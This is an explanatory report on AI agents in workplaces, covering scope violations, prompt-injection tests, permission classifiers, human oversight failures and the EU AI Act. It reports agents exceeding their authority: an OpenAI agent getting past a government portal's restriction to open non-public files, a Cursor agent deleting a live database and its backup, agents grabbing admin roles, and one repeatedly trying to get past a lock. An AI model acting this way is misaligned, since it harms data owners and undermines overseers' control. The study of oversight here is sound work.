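Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 per cent succeeded when the agent ran with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19 per cent with full access. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models, so most of the difference between them and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the models rather than from auto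 mode.

Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before the results came out. A fixed set of attacks is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker might invent next. Hostile text does not have to look like a command. In the study of asymmetric drift, code comments in favor of a different priority were enough to lead agents away from their instructions.

Clearer instructions from the employer offer limited protection here, because the wrong goal comes from outside. Employers get more protection by restricting which documents the agent reads and what it can do after reading them.

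### A workplace unlike the test

An agent that behaved well in testing may encounter things at work that the tests didn't include, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. Salle and colleagues argue that common tests also fail to show when rules are lost in summaries. A test usually sets one fixed task, and the agent's progress stays in files it can reread. At work, people add instructions as they go along, and these instructions may exist only in the conversation.

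Models can also recognise a test and behave differently, so Lim and Neo built their tests by continuing real sessions. When they had a model compare test sessions with real ones, it judged the continued sessions to be the real one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for sessions invented from scratch. Genuine sessions put through the same comparison were judged real 43 per cent of the time, so the continued sessions were nearly indistinguishable from real work.

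In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and observed failures that its tests before deployment had not captured. It paused access, then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access. Other employers can do something similar on a smaller scale by first trying an agent on their own systems with read-only access.

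### A new model under an old authorisation

A change to a default setting, like GitHub's in August, can switch an agent to a new model. The agent may then behave differently even though the employer's written rules have not changed.

Qu and colleagues found that, across 500 tasks, Claude Code went beyond its scope in 11.8 per cent of runs with MiniMax-M2.7, 12.8 per cent with GLM-4.6 and 27.7 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. The surrounding software mattered even more than the model. In OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its scope in only 1.1 per cent of runs, while GLM-4.6 had the highest rate of the three at 4.5 per cent. The automatic judge was somewhat too strict. In a sample of 50 runs, human checkers agreed with about three-quarters of the violations it reported.

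These models came from different developers, so the figures don't show how a typical update changes a model's behaviour. They do suggest that a model's record in one product is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A replacement model may also do better on one limit and worse on another. In Lim and Neo's study, each of the three models had the worst result in a different scenario. An employer should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model or the product changes, even if nobody has changed the authorisation.

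### Errors passed between agents

When several agents share a job, an agent that takes over from another can continue its departure from the instructions. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the share portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted when they started fresh, but they continued in the wrong direction when they took over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

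Delegation can also hide the fact that no person authorized an action. Suppose the purchasing agent decides by itself to spend 900 euros on seals and tells a second agent to place the order. The second agent receives this as an instruction from its user and follows it, so its log shows nothing wrong. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, while it can still detect that no person asked for it. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first.

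### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a very reliable agent can be likely to go wrong somewhere in a long task. Suppose each action has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the agent's scope. The probability that 1,000 actions all stay in scope is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one departure.

The chance is about 10 per cent over 100 actions and 95 per cent over 3,000. The factory's agent placed 140 orders last month, so if each order took seven actions, the agent took nearly 1,000. The chance per action would have to fall to roughly one in 20,000 to bring the risk over 1,000 actions down to 5 per cent.

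In practice, an agent's chances of departing from its instructions are not independent from one action to the next. Many actions, such as reading a stock level, offer no opportunity to do anything forbidden. Departures also tend to cluster, because losing one rule affects everything that follows. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, Kimi K3 tried six times to get past the same lock.

If departures cluster in a few sessions, far fewer sessions contain one. Suppose one session in ten loses a rule, after which each of its 1,000 actions has a 1 per cent chance of leaving scope, while the other nine have no departures. The average is still 0.1 per cent per action, but only about 10 per cent of sessions contain a departure, instead of 63 per cent, and those sessions contain about ten each. The 63 per cent figure is better read as a warning that longer sessions carry more risk than as a forecast. It could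 also be too low if the 0.1 per cent rate comes from short sessions and the risk rises as summaries accumulate.

### Cases from practice

Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, during a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for in that case. Each time, the classifier flagged the action before it ran, and the agent either found a safer way or checked with the user.

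In June 2026, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked some of the information, the agent got past the restriction and opened non-public files before anyone noticed. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

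An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review for misaligned behaviour, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected it, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Without seeing the agent's instructions, outsiders can't tell whether it broke a rule or was never given one.

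This was a test that reached real systems, but Qu and colleagues mention a case closer to ordinary business. In 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on a database migration for the company PocketOS when it erased the live database and a backup stored in the same place. Jer Crane, who reported the loss publicly, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. No one was asked to confirm it. Whatever the cause, a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage.

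### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that such departures happen and how long they can go unnoticed, but not how common they are, because nobody reports the migrations that went well. Losing one database in a thousand migrations would be a reason to stop using the agent, while losing one in ten million might compare well with human administrators. Legal duties to report serious incidents, such as the one in the AI Act, will reveal more failures but not how many runs went well.

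The reports are also a selective sample. Anthropic's three examples come from an announcement promoting auto mode, and they exclude anything the classifier missed. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave better.

Percentages can mislead in the same way. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, the comparison could come out differently for all sessions if the systems flagged the two groups at different rates.

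The factory can calculate how often the agent broke the spending limit because its log also records uneventful orders. Of the 140 orders the agent placed alone, six, or about 4 per cent, exceeded the 500-euro limit. To calculate a similar rate for the postponed service, someone would have to count how often the agent opened the calendar without changing the dates.

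## Why human supervisors miss errors

The log the factory's planner reads contained all six oversized orders and the postponed service. People who supervise automatic systems have missed errors like these for decades, in cockpits and control rooms and now when overseeing AI agents. If the planner read the log and noticed nothing, that alone wouldn't show she was careless, though her manager might think so.

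Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but then rely on a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice at the work and has to step in when it is hardest.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias, which the AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A planner might approve an order for seals because the agent recommended it, even though she saw a full shelf of them that morning. She might also miss a postponed service because the agent didn't flag it.

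In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how far experts follow an AI agent. According to the Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (Mediafax), 50 analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advisory programme for farms should continue. The task involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers picked one option at random for each choice and had the agent argue for it without distorting the data.

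The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who already had a preference changed their choice in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent used the agent's arguments to explain their decisions, but only 15 per cent said the arguments came from an AI.

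Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake here. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports Anthropic's caveats that the study covered one task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agents to push an option. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, notes that the effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant by the usual standard in the main analysis.

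Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. This result is more worrying for supervision, because a supervisor who believes she has judged for herself has little reason to check again.

TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI, they were about a third as accurate as people without one, but nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only slightly. The results do not show how often people at work receive wrong suggestions.

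### Watching for rare errors

People also pay less attention when they rarely find errors. Inc. Russia quotes a professor at Drexel University who calls this a hidden risk of AI. A system may work reliably for months, so employees get used to checks that change nothing. When it fails, their employer expects them to step in and answer for the error. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with programming agents, cites evidence that people also pay less attention to repeated computer warnings over time.

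A more reliable agent can therefore be harder to supervise. With six bad orders among 140 a month, the planner comes across one every few days. If the rate fell to one in a thousand, she would read about seven months of good orders between errors. The factory would still be better off with far fewer errors, but it should not assume that she would catch the same share of them.

### Losing track of the work

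Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who have handed a task to automation find it harder to notice a failure and take over by hand. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being out of the loop is mainly a matter of lacking information. A supervisor may still have the power to act but no longer know what is happening.

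*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a lack of manual flying practice contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, in which pilots monitor more than they fly. When ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the aircraft's computers gave primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

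Someone who approves an agent's actions in an office usually has more time than a pilot, but may have less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files contributed to 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

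Even a supervisor who understands a command may not know enough to judge it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. One command concerned a settings file on the user's computer. Giving the agent access to that file is much riskier if the user keeps the keys to online services there, as many developers do, but players cannot learn from the prompt whether this user does.

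### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks for permission too often, people may develop approval fatigue and stop reading the prompts or turn them off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files. Some users had switched on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk.

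Employers can easily mistake repeated approval for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may instead reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Refusing also takes effort, because agents usually try another route after a refusal, which may lead to another request.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with an AI agent in an environment set up for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about.

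Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. This is a form of seeded test, which places known, harmless errors among real cases to see whether the supervisor catches them.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. About 17 per cent of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not change with the length of the session.

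Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were paid to work on artificial projects, so they might have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at stake. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people and could partly reflect who they were. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous prompt. The experiment also can't show whether someone who catches one dangerous command becomes more alert to the next.

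Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the check.

People catch more threats when they are looking for them. Across 40,000 plays of the game that scalex.dev describes, players caught about two threats in three. They knew that the game contained threats, whereas Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect one. The contrast is only suggestive, because the game was not a controlled study and its commands were different. But a planner at work is closer to the testers' position than the players'.

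### What a person adds to an automated check

A person may add less protection to a check than an employer hopes. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
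| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0 per cent. If the tester could also have stopped commands, the total would have been 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to every decision would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their own detection rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's decisions. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. These commands apparently also looked harmless to people, so human review was least useful where the check had failed.

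The result would be much worse if the person could overrule the check. If the 937 commands it flagged went to someone who approved them as readily as the testers did, 800 would go ahead and the overall detection rate would drop to 13 per cent. People would probably look harder at a command that a check had already flagged, but an employer should find out how much harder before letting them overrule the check.

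### More requests than anyone can read

Even an attentive supervisor can run out of time. Suppose the factory now has 12 agents, each sending the planner 30 requests an hour, and she needs 20 seconds to read a request and decide. Reviewing an hour's requests would take her 12 × 30 × 20 = 7,200 seconds, but an hour has only 3,600. She can spend ten seconds on each request, or read half of them properly and let 180 an hour pile up. If she approves those 180 unread, the log will look as though she reviewed all 360.

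Requests from six agents would fill her whole hour, leaving no time to plan maintenance. If she can spare a quarter of her time, she can read 45 requests an hour, fewer than four from each of the 12 agents, and training won't close a gap that large.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce describes pressure similar to that in the invented factory. According to Inc. Russia, the agents' combined working hours passed those of the staff in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to reply. Anthropic's staff probably use agents far more than staff at most companies do, but other employers might also push people to approve faster, because an agent can sit idle while someone reads its work.

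### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

An agent can reduce the number of decisions users face by proposing a plan and asking for approval once. In Claude Code, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single actions. A plan is also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line.

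The 39 per cent is a rejection rate, though, not a detection rate, because Anthropic's experiment did not hide a dangerous step in a plan to see who noticed. A plan can also leave out the step that later causes the damage. "Update the maintenance calendar" sounds harmless, but it doesn't show whether the agent will change two dates or 200.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

An automated check can also approve the routine actions and leave the doubtful ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

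One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the ten that a model marked doubtful. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decided on every action | Saw only doubtful actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
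| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The check removed eight of the 18 prompts with only a modest loss of protection. It had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so in that group they went ahead only when a person approved them, which happened 46 per cent of the time. This supports the worry about letting people overrule a check.

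The written rules protected people least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so had to decide again each time. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants still reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements.

Nothing real was at stake, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes. Some unrequested actions were mild enough that a user might have welcomed them. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, far more than most supervisors would see at work. This may help explain why these participants blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did.

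Sending the planner only the doubtful cases could bring back the problem of rare errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of 0.4 per cent for auto mode's false-alarm rate in real use. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the check would flag about 40 harmless actions for each dangerous one. The planner would have plenty of time to read them, at fewer than two an hour, but she would soon learn that flagged actions were nearly always fine.

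### Reversible actions and fixed limits

If an action can be undone, a supervisor doesn't have to catch the error before it happens. If the factory's calendar kept its old versions, for example, anyone who noticed 200 wrong service dates on Friday could restore Monday's version. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. That would help people focus on the irreversible ones, although the study did not measure how much this would improve their performance. The factory may be able to cancel an order, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price list to a supplier.

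Fixed limits don't rely on anyone noticing an error. One example is a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside it. Anthropic has reported that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. If the planner's requests fell by the same share, from 360 an hour to about 58, she could read each hour's requests in 19 minutes.

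Fixed limits also have the clearest evidence of preventing harm. In Ying and colleagues' simulations, agents did nothing unauthorised when the forbidden action was impossible, even if they no longer had the rule against it. But someone has to set the limits correctly and maintain them. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. A 500-euro limit on each order from the factory's account would block an order for 4,900 euros, but not 30 unnecessary orders for 400 euros each.

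### When the automated check fails

Employers may hesitate to rely on automated checks because these fail too. In Anthropic's experiment, the check let through 116 clearly dangerous commands. It had done worse on real cases of overeager behaviour, missing 17 per cent. Ji and colleagues also found misses when they used deliberately ambiguous requests. Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed on his blog that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead.

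Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real programming work, then strengthened the check against the attacks that had succeeded. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these rates do not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

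Companies that use the same check also share its blind spots. An inattentive planner affects one factory, but an attacker who finds a gap in the check could exploit it at many companies. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions have the agent fetch a second tool as a normal part of setup. That tool then steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

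These are good reasons not to depend on a check alone, but they do little to support having a person approve every prompt again. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Willison's own conclusion is to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An employer can also reserve human approval for a few high-stakes actions, as Anthropic recommends for changes to live systems. Someone who reviews five such requests a day can read each one closely, which is impossible at 360 an hour.

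### The moral crumple zone

If the planner approves one of those 360 requests and the action wipes the maintenance calendar, the log will record her approval, but probably not that her employer gave her 12 agents to watch or that the provider designed a prompt with a single line of code.

Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

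Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error.

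The same thing happened more quickly in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

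Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not examine legal liability.

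The nearest human does not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault when the accidents became public, and partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

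A supervisor's blame depends on how much control she had, and the workload calculation is one way to judge that. She had 7,200 seconds of review to do every hour, so no planner in her position could have read the fatal request properly, and the fault lies mainly with whoever arranged the work. If she had received ten requests an hour, each with a clear description and a warning that the action was irreversible, she would have a much weaker excuse.

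### "Humanwashing"

Wilson and colleagues argue that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without saying what the human does. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing, in which companies make products sound better for the environment than they are. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

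A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combinations did worse on decisions but better on creative tasks. Working together lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it otherwise. If this pattern holds, human review of an AI's decisions could become less useful as the AI improves.

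Wilson and colleagues also draw on Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by letting public agencies adopt flawed algorithms because a person is nominally in charge, and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues leaves some room for human oversight. A supervisor who makes the average decision slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters. But the results from the 1,053 testers give little reason to expect that from someone who answers one prompt after another.

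Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control, but they take this as a reason to design oversight better. In their view, an overseer must understand the system well enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to act effectively. The organisation must also provide the time and make clear who is responsible for what. They also distinguish between taking over from a failed system, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either person or AI could alone. A supervisor might manage the first without the last, so a supervisor could still be useful for stopping a system in an emergency even if human-AI teams perform poorly on average.

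Their framework is a proposal, and they acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood. The framework does not refute Wilson and colleagues, who ask for evidence that a particular supervisor makes a difference. An employer who claims to have a human in the loop could provide some of that evidence by recording how many known errors the supervisor catches and how many good actions the supervisor stops.

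## What the EU AI Act requires

The factory would not break the AI Act's oversight rules even if its planner missed every oversized order. Those rules cover only high-risk systems, and an agent that buys spare parts is usually not one. They also don't apply yet, because a July 2026 EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

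### Which workplace systems are high-risk

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One covers a system that is a product already under EU safety law, such as a lift, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Omnibus took machinery, including warehouse robots, out of this direct regime.

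The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Point 4 covers employment. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, it includes systems that target job advertisements, filter CVs or evaluate candidates. It also includes systems used to make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. A system that ranks 300 job applicants is therefore on the list.

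Point 2 covers safety components of critical infrastructure, which means digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's test is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. The test would cover software that closes a valve when the pressure in a gas main rises too fast, but not software that only keeps hackers out.

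The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". In the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Why human approval does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person approves everything it does. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which adding a person does not change. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk classification, so a provider can't use it to avoid that classification.

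DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision, as long as its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it only does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed
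- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The first exception could cover software that converts CVs to one format and marks duplicates, but not software that scores the CVs, because the European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as merely procedural. The Commission also does not regard a specific recommendation about a case as preparation.

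None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for recruitment decisions that depart from a company's earlier pattern. This could fit the third exception, but not if the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Since most of the uses in point 4 involve evaluating someone, the exceptions will probably help few employers.

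The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and it must also register the system. The authorities can ask for the documents later.

### The purchasing agent and a shift agent

The factory's purchasing agent and a programming agent that maintains a stock script both fall outside the class because nothing on the list covers buying parts or maintaining such a script. Either could still do harm. The purchasing agent postponed a press's service, and a badly maintained press can injure someone. But the agent is not a component of the press, and the factory is not critical infrastructure. A waterworks that let the same agent decide when to service its safety valves would find it harder to argue that the agent falls outside the class.

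A provider's marketing could also make an ordinary agent high-risk. If the provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the brochure showed the agent ranking job applicants. Many providers describe their agents this broadly. If the Commission keeps this part of its draft, some agents could be high-risk even at companies that use them only to write code.

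Suppose the head of maintenance also has the agent draw up the shifts. She gives it two years of work records, from which it identifies who repairs presses fastest and who often swaps Friday shifts, and it assigns people accordingly. This is task allocation based on individual behaviour, so it is on the list of high-risk uses. The agent also evaluates each worker's reliability, which is profiling, so no exception can apply. The agent would be high-risk even if the planner approved every roster by hand. If it only rotated the names in a fixed order, it would probably not be high-risk.

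If one agent scored the workers and another filled in the roster, the European Commission would still assess them together, because their combined output influences decisions about individuals. It explicitly applies this approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

### When an employer becomes a provider

The factory may have taken on the provider's duties, in addition to its own, when it used a purchasing agent to allocate shifts. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25, a company can take on these duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or by substantially modifying such a system. It can also do so by changing the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

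The last of these, changing a system's intended purpose, is the easiest to do by accident because it may take no programming. The factory only had to give the agent the work records and a new instruction. As the provider, the factory would be responsible for the system's design, its technical documentation and the formal assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Few maintenance departments could meet these obligations. It is less clear whether a planner who asks a chatbot once for a draft roster has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

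The Omnibus changed the original seller's duties to a customer in this position. The seller stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. It must hand over enough documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The seller has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

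Sellers will have good reason to include such a clause, since excluding high-risk uses also helps keep their own product out of the high-risk class. The factory could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. Another part of Article 25 requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amended text does not specify how that duty fits with the seller's exemption. An employer would be safer asking the seller before giving an agent any data about workers.

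### What Article 14 requires of the system

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A shift agent whose only record is an unreadable file of several thousand lines would probably fail this requirement.

Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, during both proper use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably expected human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act).

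This could matter for the recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 applications. If the manual requires a person to review each rejection, letting 280 go through unread is predictable misuse. A provider that took the paragraph seriously might design the system so that it can't reject an applicant until someone has opened their file.

Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, for example by having it block a roster until someone approves it. The provider can also identify measures for the employer to carry out, such as a monthly comparison of who worked nights.

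Either way, the provider has to choose the measures before the system reaches the employer, so it can match them only to the autonomy it intends or can foresee. If the factory later lets the shift agent publish rosters by itself, the factory may be relying on measures designed for an agent that always waited for approval.

The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable its supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are invented.

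| What the supervisor must be able to do | What this could mean for the shift agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The planner knows that the agent has too little data on new staff, and can see when one person gets most of the nights |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her that a complete roster may still be a bad one |
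| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a reliability score of 70 compares a worker with colleagues and is not a 70 per cent chance of turning up |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can write the roster by hand or move one worker |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the agent, and last week's roster stays in force |

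Article 14 requires that a halted system be in a safe state, meaning that it can cause no further harm, but leaves the provider to work out what that state is. This is hard to define for software. If the planner stops the agent after it has deleted the old roster but before it has published the new one, nobody knows who is working that night. A stop button therefore needs a rule for unfinished work, such as restoring the previous version.

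The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is the article's only numerical requirement, and it will apply to few employers.

### Ability to intervene and actual detection

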